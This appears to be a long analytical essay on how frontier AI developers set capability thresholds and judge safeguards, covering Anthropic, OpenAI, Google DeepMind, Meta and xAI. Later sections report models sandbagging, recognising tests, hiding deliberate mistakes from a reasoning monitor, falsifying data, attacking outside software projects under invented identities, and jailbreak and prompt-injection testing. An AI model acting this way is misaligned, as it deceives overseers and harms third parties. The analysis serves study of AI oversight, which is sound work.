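Frontier developers publish capability thresholds rather than a risk budget like the one in the invented example, but readers can infer from a threshold how much risk the developer is willing to accept. Suppose a pool's manager requires a lifeguard only when more than ten children are in the water. She has accepted the risk of ten children swimming unwatched, even if she has never said what chance of a drowning is acceptable. Likewise, a developer that requires extra safeguards only above a capability threshold has accepted the risk from a model just below it.

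Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that when a company leaves its risk tolerance unstated, outsiders find it hard to examine and may not notice when the company raises it.

### Working backwards from a threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.

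Anthropic doesn't put a number on "significantly". Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, cites a study that measured an uplift of 1.42 times from models released in 2025. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was not very worried by an uplift of that size. He was more concerned about something like a tenfold increase, or about models that let people do things they otherwise couldn't. If we assume for simplicity that the uplift applies to the chance of a whole attack succeeding, the tolerance follows in three steps.

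1. Take the most capable model still below the threshold. On a strict reading of "significantly", it makes an attack almost 1.42 times as likely to succeed. On a lenient reading, it makes an attack almost ten times as likely.
2. Apply the threat model. For the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic without further help from AI, use Righetti's 0.15% and the 0.3% from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.
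3. Estimate the added harm. The strict reading and Righetti's figure give 0.15% × 0.42, or 0.063 percentage points a year. The lenient reading and the survey's figure give 0.3% × 9, or 2.7 points. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, that would mean between 63 and 2,700 expected deaths a year.

The highest result is 43 times the lowest, even though this example varies only the baseline estimate and the meaning of one word.

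The risk could also be lower than either result, because the calculation assumes that every attacker uses this model and that it has no safeguards. Developers often add safeguards to models that are still below a threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) says it does so as part of its standard development process. According to the news site gentic.news, Anthropic concluded that its Mythos 5 model had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons but added protections against them anyway. The inferred tolerance is therefore the risk that a policy permits, which may be higher than the risk the company takes.

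Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons span an even wider range. Mowshowitz reports them as a 1% to 10% chance that a given state or group tries to build such a weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that the weapon is then used, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each state or group. About ten of them would bring the total to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50, matching the lowest and highest totals he reports. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, and Mowshowitz thought even the top was too low.

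The exercise is useful even when the range is this wide. The hypothetical developer's board set aside 0.04% a year for biological misuse, and both results above exceed that. The company's staff would have reason to lower the threshold, or to require some safeguards below it, without first deciding which estimate is right.

### The thresholds in force

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, from July, as its current policy. OpenAI's current thresholds are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, and the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and amended it in April 2026, adding Tracked Capability Levels in some domains. Meta published a *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025.

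The four companies organise their thresholds differently. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, OpenAI rates a model High if the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In its 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes, worked back to scenarios that could produce them, and rated a model Moderate, High or Critical by how much it would help someone carry out a scenario.

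All four cover biological weapons, so their wording on that subject is the easiest to compare.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | Significantly help them make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Take the place of a world-leading specialist in developing a weapon at least as bad as COVID-19 |
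| OpenAI, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or no one | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work without human help |
| Google DeepMind, first level | People with low to medium resources | Help them enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
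| Meta, High | Whoever the scenario describes | Significantly help with a catastrophic scenario, but not enough to make it possible |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help beyond what the person could have managed without the model. Anthropic's "significantly" and OpenAI's "meaningful" probably describe a similar amount of help, but outsiders can't tell, because neither word comes with a quantity. Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk tolerance because it refers to expected harm, which combines the likelihood and severity of an outcome, but it lacks a figure for how much added harm is too much.

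Meta reserved its Critical rating for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If an attacker could cause the same catastrophe with a rival's model, Meta's model would not qualify as Critical. The risk Meta accepted under this rule therefore depended partly on what its competitors had already released. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several developers measure their risk against one another, they could lower their standards together.

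A fixed baseline year keeps small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline, but its threshold for known weapons gives no year. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous one, and each made an attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed, an attack would be 7.6 times as likely to succeed after five models. The developer could still truthfully say that no single release had made much difference. The drawback of a fixed year is that, as other tools improve, the comparison counts help that attackers could now get elsewhere, so a developer may have to protect a model that adds little to the danger.

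### What a test can rule out

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help a terrorist start an epidemic, so developers use proxy evaluations, which are safer tasks that require some of the same abilities. They might ask a model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure, or see whether volunteers do better at harmless laboratory work with an AI's help.

Anthropic links one proxy to one threshold unusually clearly. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. To judge how close a model is, Anthropic uses CoBench, a set of problems that arose inside the company and that its staff have solved. A model's score is the share of problems whose root cause it can find. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score about 85%. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%,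 and a more capable model that Anthropic keeps for internal use scored 62.8%.

Proxy tests can rule out a dangerous ability but can rarely confirm one. If a model can't find the mistake in a written procedure, it probably can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work. A model that finds every mistake might still be a poor guide, because the test leaves out obtaining materials, handling equipment and recovering from failures. Once a model passes every proxy test, the developer can no longer cite the results as evidence that the model is safe, but they don't prove that it is dangerous either.

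A low score rules out an ability only if the testers got the model's best work. When Anthropic reviewed its own testing in 2024, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of badly underestimating a model was low. A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists sandbagging among the problems for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

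Anthropic's first policy included a numerical safety margin to allow for error. Its tests were meant to show that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect a model's abilities. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, and instead required its staff to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

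Because of these limits, developers now sometimes act when they can't rule out a capability, rather than waiting to confirm it. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, adding stronger protections while still unsure whether the model had reached the threshold for biological weapons. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI tightened its security and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. It concluded that Astra had reached the threshold in September, several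 weeks after it began taking these precautions.

This kind of trigger lowers the implied tolerance, because a developer must add protection when it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability, even if the model may not have it. Someone still has to decide how much doubt should set off the trigger, since every capable model would do so if ruling out an ability required certainty. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It still decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold. However, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

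Gentic.news argues that because capabilities are hard to measure, developers are biased towards concluding that a model has not crossed a threshold. It favours intermediate warning levels, which are easier to confirm and would make developers act sooner.

### When a developer moves the line

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and the 2025 version kept only High and Critical. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it wanted clear thresholds that each led to specific commitments. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concedes that the lower levels had little practical effect, since every good model was at least Medium by then and people agreed that Medium models were fit for release. It still objects to the change, because the four levels had helped people think about how dangerous a model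 was. Removing the lower levels made it harder for outsiders to see a model approaching High, though it did not by itself allow OpenAI to release anything riskier.

Other changes in the same revision affected the tolerance more directly. The 2023 version had thresholds for persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour. OpenAI removed that risk from the framework and now handles it through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk. Those other measures may work well, but the framework no longer requires OpenAI to add safeguards or stop development, however persuasive a model becomes. OpenAI also removed the thresholds for nuclear and radiological weapons and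 moved these risks to the list of areas for further study, which also includes sandbagging.

Anthropic's 2025 threshold for novel weapons covered models that could substantially improve the ability of a moderately resourced state programme to develop weapons. Since May 2026, the threshold has covered models that can do the work of a scarce specialist. A model might make every member of an expert team twice as productive but be unable to do the work of a specialist the team lacks. It would arguably have crossed the 2025 threshold, but not the current one.

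Anthropic changed the wording to better match the threat it is concerned about. It believes a shortage of experts is the main barrier to developing such weapons, and testers can compare a model with a specialist more easily than they can measure its help to a state programme. Mowshowitz accepted this as a reasonable main scenario but worried about ignoring the others.

### The AI research threshold

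Anthropic has had even more trouble with its threshold for AI research. In March 2025 it set two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026 Anthropic found it hard to rule out that a model had reached the lower level. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, and the new version had no threshold for entry-level work. A separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings covers some of the same danger, including sabotage by models that Anthropic uses in its own research. Anthropic also says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with lighter requirements.

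OpenAI sets its High threshold for self-improvement lower than Anthropic's current one. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, such a model needs only security controls.

Anthropic's current threshold is met if its models become able to replace all its researchers, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, from three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, they would have to improve by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

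Anthropic has narrowed this definition twice. The February 2026 wording could have meant doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified the pace of progress and described the change as a clarification. The pace of progress is harder to double, because researchers who do twice as much work don't necessarily make discoveries twice as fast.

In July Anthropic decided that another case would not meet the threshold. Suppose AI tools double what researchers achieve, but new improvements also become twice as hard to find. Progress would continue at its old pace, though it would be half as fast without AI. Anthropic excluded this case because it wanted to detect the start of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, and a steady trend may continue without speeding up. This is a sensible reading of the original purpose, but it means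 Anthropic could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing the threshold.

The July change took effect on the 8th, and the *Risk Report* published in August assessed Anthropic's models as they stood on the 15th. Anthropic concluded that AI had accelerated progress by less than a factor of two. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to separate 1.97 from 2. The NRC avoids this difficulty by not drawing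 sharp boundaries between its bands.

On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when Anthropic observes or expects a doubling. Zinner points out that waiting for test results could make the decision too late, because the research that produced a model is over by the time anyone can measure its abilities. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic had redacted some of its predictions from METR's published work to avoid helping competitors and did not say in the filing how much acceleration it expected or when.

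Mowshowitz expects developers to change or get around a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions with an obviously risky model even if it is technically below the threshold. He thinks developers should be able to loosen thresholds, since they would otherwise avoid setting strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons for a change when a release is pending. JPMorgan's executives also had an argument that the old measure was wrong when they raised a limit the bank was breaching.

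Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic at least publishes old versions of its safety policy, marked-up changes and a short reason for each revision.

### How outsiders rate the policies

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria, most of them based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

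They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median, though the score varies by subject.

| Subject | Median score | Score from copying the best of each |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

Under risk analysis and evaluation, Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm, then derive paired thresholds from it, as Campos and colleagues propose. Every company scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, even a qualitative one.

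A developer can improve its governance by copying a rival or a bank, but no rival has a good risk tolerance to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI risk analysis may need methods still in development.

The scores have several limits. SaferAI wrote the framework that it used as the benchmark, so a company loses marks for managing risk differently. The ratings cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They also measure whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a developer that announced a reckless tolerance of one catastrophe every ten years and carefully linked its thresholds to it could score better on this part than a cautious developer that wrote only "low". Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the study.

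The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, publishes a broader *AI Safety Index*. It uses 33 indicators in six domains, and many of them cover things other than a company's safety policy, such as the harm its current models do and how much information it shares. A company can therefore earn a fair grade without revealing how much catastrophic risk it accepts. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for existential safety, the domain that covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

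## Judging when safeguards are sufficient

Once a model passes a capability threshold, its developer must decide how much protection is enough. The invented developer could allow its safeguards against biological misuse to fail in at most 0.4% of attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish no such figure. OpenAI has a panel judge the evidence, and Anthropic asks for a strong argument. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set numerical ceilings in 2025 and removed them in 2026.

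### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives a procedure for judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

1. Staff list the plausible ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm.
2. They choose safeguards against each one.
3. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and set an efficacy threshold, the result it has to achieve.
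4. They write a Safeguards Report, which matches each route to harm with its safeguards, describes how effective those are, assesses the residual risk and notes weaknesses in the evidence.
5. The Safety Advisory Group weighs the report against the model's capabilities and the threat model. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

If OpenAI had a risk budget, it would apply in the third step, where the efficacy thresholds would have to keep residual risk within the budget. The framework doesn't include these thresholds or explain how staff should choose them. It does give examples of claims staff might make about a model and how they might test each one.

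| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Malicious users can't get dangerous help | How much effort testers need to jailbreak the model |
| The company would catch misuse in time | How much misuse the monitors detect, and how long staff take to fix a new jailbreak |
| Only trustworthy people have access | Signs of abuse as the company gradually lets in more users |
| The model would not choose to cause harm | Its behaviour when testers try to provoke deception or harmful actions |
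| Overseers would stop a misbehaving model | How often monitors catch a model that testers have trained to misbehave |
| The model has no means of causing harm | Whether it can break out of deliberately weakened versions of its restrictions |

Every plausible known route to severe harm needs at least one claim that covers it. A route that nobody has identified gets no safeguard, and the framework sets aside no share of risk for such routes, unlike the invented developer, which kept a 10% reserve for them.

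OpenAI used to check safeguards by repeating its dangerous-capability tests with the safeguards in place, an approach it now calls flawed. A model that refused every test question would have passed, even if a simple jailbreak could make it answer.

The standard can also change, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements. To do so, it must judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions should prevent a race to the bottom, but the meaning of "sufficiently" still depends partly on what the least careful company does.

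### A strong argument and a minimum level of protection

Anthropic recommends that AI developers make a strong argument that a model won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known biological and chemical weapons, it expects developers to show that attackers would struggle to bypass the safeguards reliably and for long, and that opportunistic thieves couldn't steal the model's weights. For novel weapons, the argument has to hold against well-funded teams. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation.

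The recommendation sets two standards, with "significantly" limiting how much a model may raise the risk and "strong" describing how good the evidence must be. A developer might have excellent evidence that its model raises the risk a little, or weak evidence that it doesn't raise the risk at all. Without a number for either standard, two honest reviewers could disagree about which of these cases should pass.

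Anthropic's promise for its own models is easier to check. The company will keep protections at least as robust as its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) set. In 2024 it planned these in four layers: limits on access, classifiers that screen requests and answers as the model writes, slower monitoring for anything the classifiers miss, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks.

This promise keeps protection from getting worse, but risk can still rise. If a new model doubles the added chance of a successful attack and the safeguards stay the same, the residual risk doubles while the company keeps its promise. For novel weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, although it recommends that the industry meet a higher standard for novel weapons than for known ones.

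One of Anthropic's goals for models that can automate AI research is for its own testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses. This goal is unusually concrete, and staff could check it by comparing what the two groups find. However, it measures the testers' skill, and excellent testers may still break a company's safeguards every week.

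### xAI's two ceilings

The framework xAI (2025) issued in December had two numerical criteria for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set xAI developed with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks. Its rate of dishonesty also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

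The advantage of these ceilings over OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording was that a model could clearly fail them. But xAI did not derive them from a stated level of acceptable risk, and it gave no reason for choosing 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. A limit on single questions is also a poor guide to whether a determined attacker would succeed. If each rewording of a question had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 14 rewordings would be slightly more likely than not to get one.

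The ceiling on dishonesty was weaker still. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch about an earlier version of the framework with the same ceilings, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. According to the LessWrong copy of the post, xAI said the results for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, raised no serious concerns because people would not use it as a general assistant, but the ceiling had no exception for coding models.

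In June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the framework with one that has neither ceiling. The new framework requires risks to be "acceptable", with a safety margin, but doesn't quantify either. xAI could probably have tightened the first ceiling instead, because in April its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had reported that the new model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack.

### The safeguards on GPT-6 Astra

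On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had classed as Critical for cybersecurity, sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It had delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened the safeguards, and it released the model two days after the announcement. OpenAI had considered two ways Astra could cause harm. An attacker could use it to break into well-defended systems, or Astra could break into them without anyone asking it to.

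OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection. Suppose a criminal asks Astra to write an attack on a bank's payment system.

- Refusal: OpenAI has trained Astra to decline. If the criminal's account already looks risky, a stricter setting makes it decline a wider range of requests.
- Screening: if Astra starts to answer, a fast classifier recognises the topic and passes the conversation to a slower model, which can block the reply. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers watch Astra's internal activity and can pause the text before the criminal sees it.
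- Account checks: repeated attempts can lead to a review, tighter restrictions or a ban.
- Limited access: OpenAI reserves the most sensitive cybersecurity help for vetted users.

To guard against misbehavior by Astra itself, another monitor reads its reasoning and actions and can pause or end the conversation. It runs while Astra works, so harm may occur before it intervenes. It also can't automatically pause some requests from software developers, because it can't link them into one conversation.

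OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on many tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks about cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Refused jailbreaks about the most severe biological risks | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or blocked action | 64% | 19% |
| Seriously misbehaved in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

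For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI had other AI models write prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. Half the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, so Astra could not do well just by memorising attacks from its training. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers it uses in production, so they measured only the refusal layer.

The test with planted targets came after agents working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took the hardest exercises and hid a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the hidden copy in 55.4% of runs (56% in OpenAI's announcement). Astra never did, and it solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately.

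OpenAI also looked for jailbreaks that work on many requests. Part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The searchers could read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside firms then found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

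The framework had no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. The announcement and the system card describe Astra's protections at length, but neither sets out a general standard for them. The system card's summary of the Safeguards Report also omits the residual risk and the efficacy thresholds. The internal report has more detail and may include both.

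Outsiders therefore can't tell what score would have stopped the release. On the cyber jailbreak test, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of prompts and GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model from later in September, refused 79.8%. OpenAI released both. It rated them High rather than Critical, so it may reasonably have required less of them, but it has not published how much less.

### From test results to the chance of severe harm

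The results are good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the comparison overstates the improvement because attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biological jailbreaks, but it scored 94.3% in a separate test of how safely it responds to severe biological requests. Neither figure measures how often real attackers succeed.

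Astra is also more capable, and residual risk depends on both capability and protection. On the cyber test, the refusal layer's failure rate fell by a factor of 4.8, from 41% to 8.5%. The risk getting past this layer falls only if Astra's help is less than 4.8 times as useful to an attacker as the earlier model's.

Two tests of hacking skill lead to opposite conclusions about whether the risk remaining after refusals rose or fell. Irregular, a security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, about 2.5 times as many as the 34 solved by GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's test of breaking out of restricted software, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol against one. If usefulness to an attacker rose in proportion to the scores on Irregular's test, the remaining risk would have roughly halved, but if it rose in proportion to those on OpenAI's, the risk would have doubled.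 Test scores don't translate that directly into successful attacks, but the example shows why a higher refusal rate can't establish on its own that a release is safer than the previous one.

The other layers matter at least as much. To bring an 8.5% failure rate down to the invented developer's 0.4%, they would have to stop about 95% of the attacks that got past refusal. Multiplying the two failure rates would not give a reliable combined rate, because OpenAI tested its monitors on different examples and because the layers may not fail independently. A disguised request may get past several of them. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, much as the NRC wants backup systems that work in different ways.

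OpenAI's argument about biological weapons expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so one leaked answer should do little harm, and blocks and bans should slow the attacker down. This is convincing when every answer needs a new jailbreak but much weaker when one jailbreak works for all of them, which is why OpenAI puts so much effort into finding such universal jailbreaks. The company thinks some will probably always exist and aims to make them hard to discover.

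Even a perfect measurement of the safeguards would not establish the chance of severe harm, which also depends on how many people try to cause it and how much the model's help improves their chances. OpenAI's threat models cover attacks on power grids and other critical infrastructure, self-spreading attacks on widely used software, and intrusions into the financial system that cost billions of dollars. The system card doesn't estimate how often people would attempt these attacks or how often they would succeed. Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is therefore a judgement about the evidence as a whole, and readers can't reconstruct it from the published figures.

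### How many clean tests are enough

A developer that did have a target failure rate would need a surprisingly large number of tests to show that it had met it. If safeguards fail in a fraction *p* of independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a clean record only 5% of the time:

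(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the solution is close to:

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. A developer needs about 750 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.4%.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 75 |
| 0.4% | 750 |
| 0.04% | 7,500 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 75,000 |

The first three rates are the ones the invented developer had to meet, each under a different guess about how much its model helps an attacker. The last rate applies to each way of getting past the safeguards if an attacker can try 100 ways.

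In the invented example, each trial is a whole campaign by a persistent attacker. If a campaign took a skilled tester 200 hours, 750 of them would take 150,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work. If the safeguards failed in one trial, the number of trials needed would rise to almost 1,200. Automated attackers are much cheaper, but a developer would have to show that they are as resourceful as the people it is worried about.

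OpenAI's cyber jailbreak test was too small to support a claim like this. Astra's score of 91.5% has a margin of error from 88.4% to 94.4%, which implies that the test used roughly 350 prompts. Even if Astra had refused every one, its true failure rate could still have been nearly 0.9%.

The formula also applies to the finding of zero attacks in the test with planted targets. No attacks in 300 runs would be consistent with a true rate of up to 1%, and no attacks in 3,000 runs with up to 0.1%. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, with a simulator standing in for the real tools, and found no case in which Astra misbehaved as part of a broader plan. If the monitor would have noticed every case, the true rate is below about 1 in 18,000. A company running a million such tasks a day could still have up to about 55 cases daily.

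### Attackers who adapt

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what will happen after release, but neither is true of attacks. Even if 750 attempts by one automated attacker all fail, they are weak evidence that the safeguards will hold, because they may be variations on a few ideas. A person with a new idea could succeed on the first day.

Attackers can also share a jailbreak that works. A safeguard that failed once in 750 trials can then fail almost every time until the developer fixes it.

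Two of OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads, suggest how much the choice of attacks matters. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would work about 3% of the time. Gray Swan, a security company, used attacks from its public competitions and estimated that chance at 8.5%. The tests covered different situations, so the comparison is rough, but the outside attacks were nearly three times as successful as the internal figure would predict. Gray Swan's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was much higher, at 27%.

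Retesting old jailbreaks is worthwhile because a new model may be vulnerable to them again. But passing these tests adds little evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, because the developer has already strengthened them against those attacks. Testing with new attacks, by people who can study the safeguards and change their approach, gives better evidence. OpenAI has a similar test in which an attacker converses with the model and adjusts its strategy, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt.

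A developer could therefore set efficacy thresholds in terms of effort and time. It might require that expert testers need at least 500 hours to find a jailbreak that works on many requests, and that staff block any such jailbreak within a week. Both can be measured, and an argument like Clymer and colleagues' could connect them to the risk. The thresholds would also remain useful after someone broke the safeguards, whereas one break would disprove a claim of zero failures.

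### Models that recognise a test

A misaligned model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, and would otherwise misbehave equally often in each half, testers will see a rate of 2.5%. If it recognises every test, testers will see no misbehaviour, however many tests they run.

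Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it think. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates like Astra's were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra recognised so many tests and Apollo had only three days for the evaluation.

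Another test gave a much more worrying result than the planted targets. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs (12%). It sometimes invented identities and made useful contributions first so that the projects' developers would trust its malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%), though with a sample of that size the true rate could be as high as 1.3%.

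These results could also look worse than they should if Astra recognised the test. It often considered whether the environment was simulated, and it may have attacked only because it believed nobody would be harmed. The institute didn't know how much this affected the results and was running further experiments. But the zero result on the planted targets doesn't apply to every similar situation, and OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted services.

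In its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI tried to correct for models recognising that they were being tested. When it excluded cases where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but the correction works only if a model that recognises a test mentions it in its reasoning.

Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the resulting decline in "monitorability" among the most important facts about the release. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes but fewer than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to hide its abilities, the company probably couldn't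 catch it reliably.

Astra did this on instruction, which doesn't show that it would do so by itself. It also couldn't hide long chains of reasoning. When OpenAI had it try to solve hard mathematics problems secretly during other work, a monitor with full access always noticed. However, the finding weakens both parts of the sufficiency judgement, because a model that can hide its abilities might seem to need fewer safeguards, and one that can hide its reasoning might make its monitors look more reliable than they are. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but the system card does not give the limit.

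## Who decides on release and when a limit may be set aside

After staff have tested a model and its safeguards, someone must decide whether to release it. A board's risk appetite binds that decision if some levels of risk rule out a release whatever its benefits. If the person in charge can weigh the risk against other considerations and release the model anyway, the risk appetite only informs the decision.

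### From the test results to a yes or no

Suppose OpenAI wants to release a model that has reached a High or Critical threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the decision takes four steps.

1. Staff send the Safety Advisory Group a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards.
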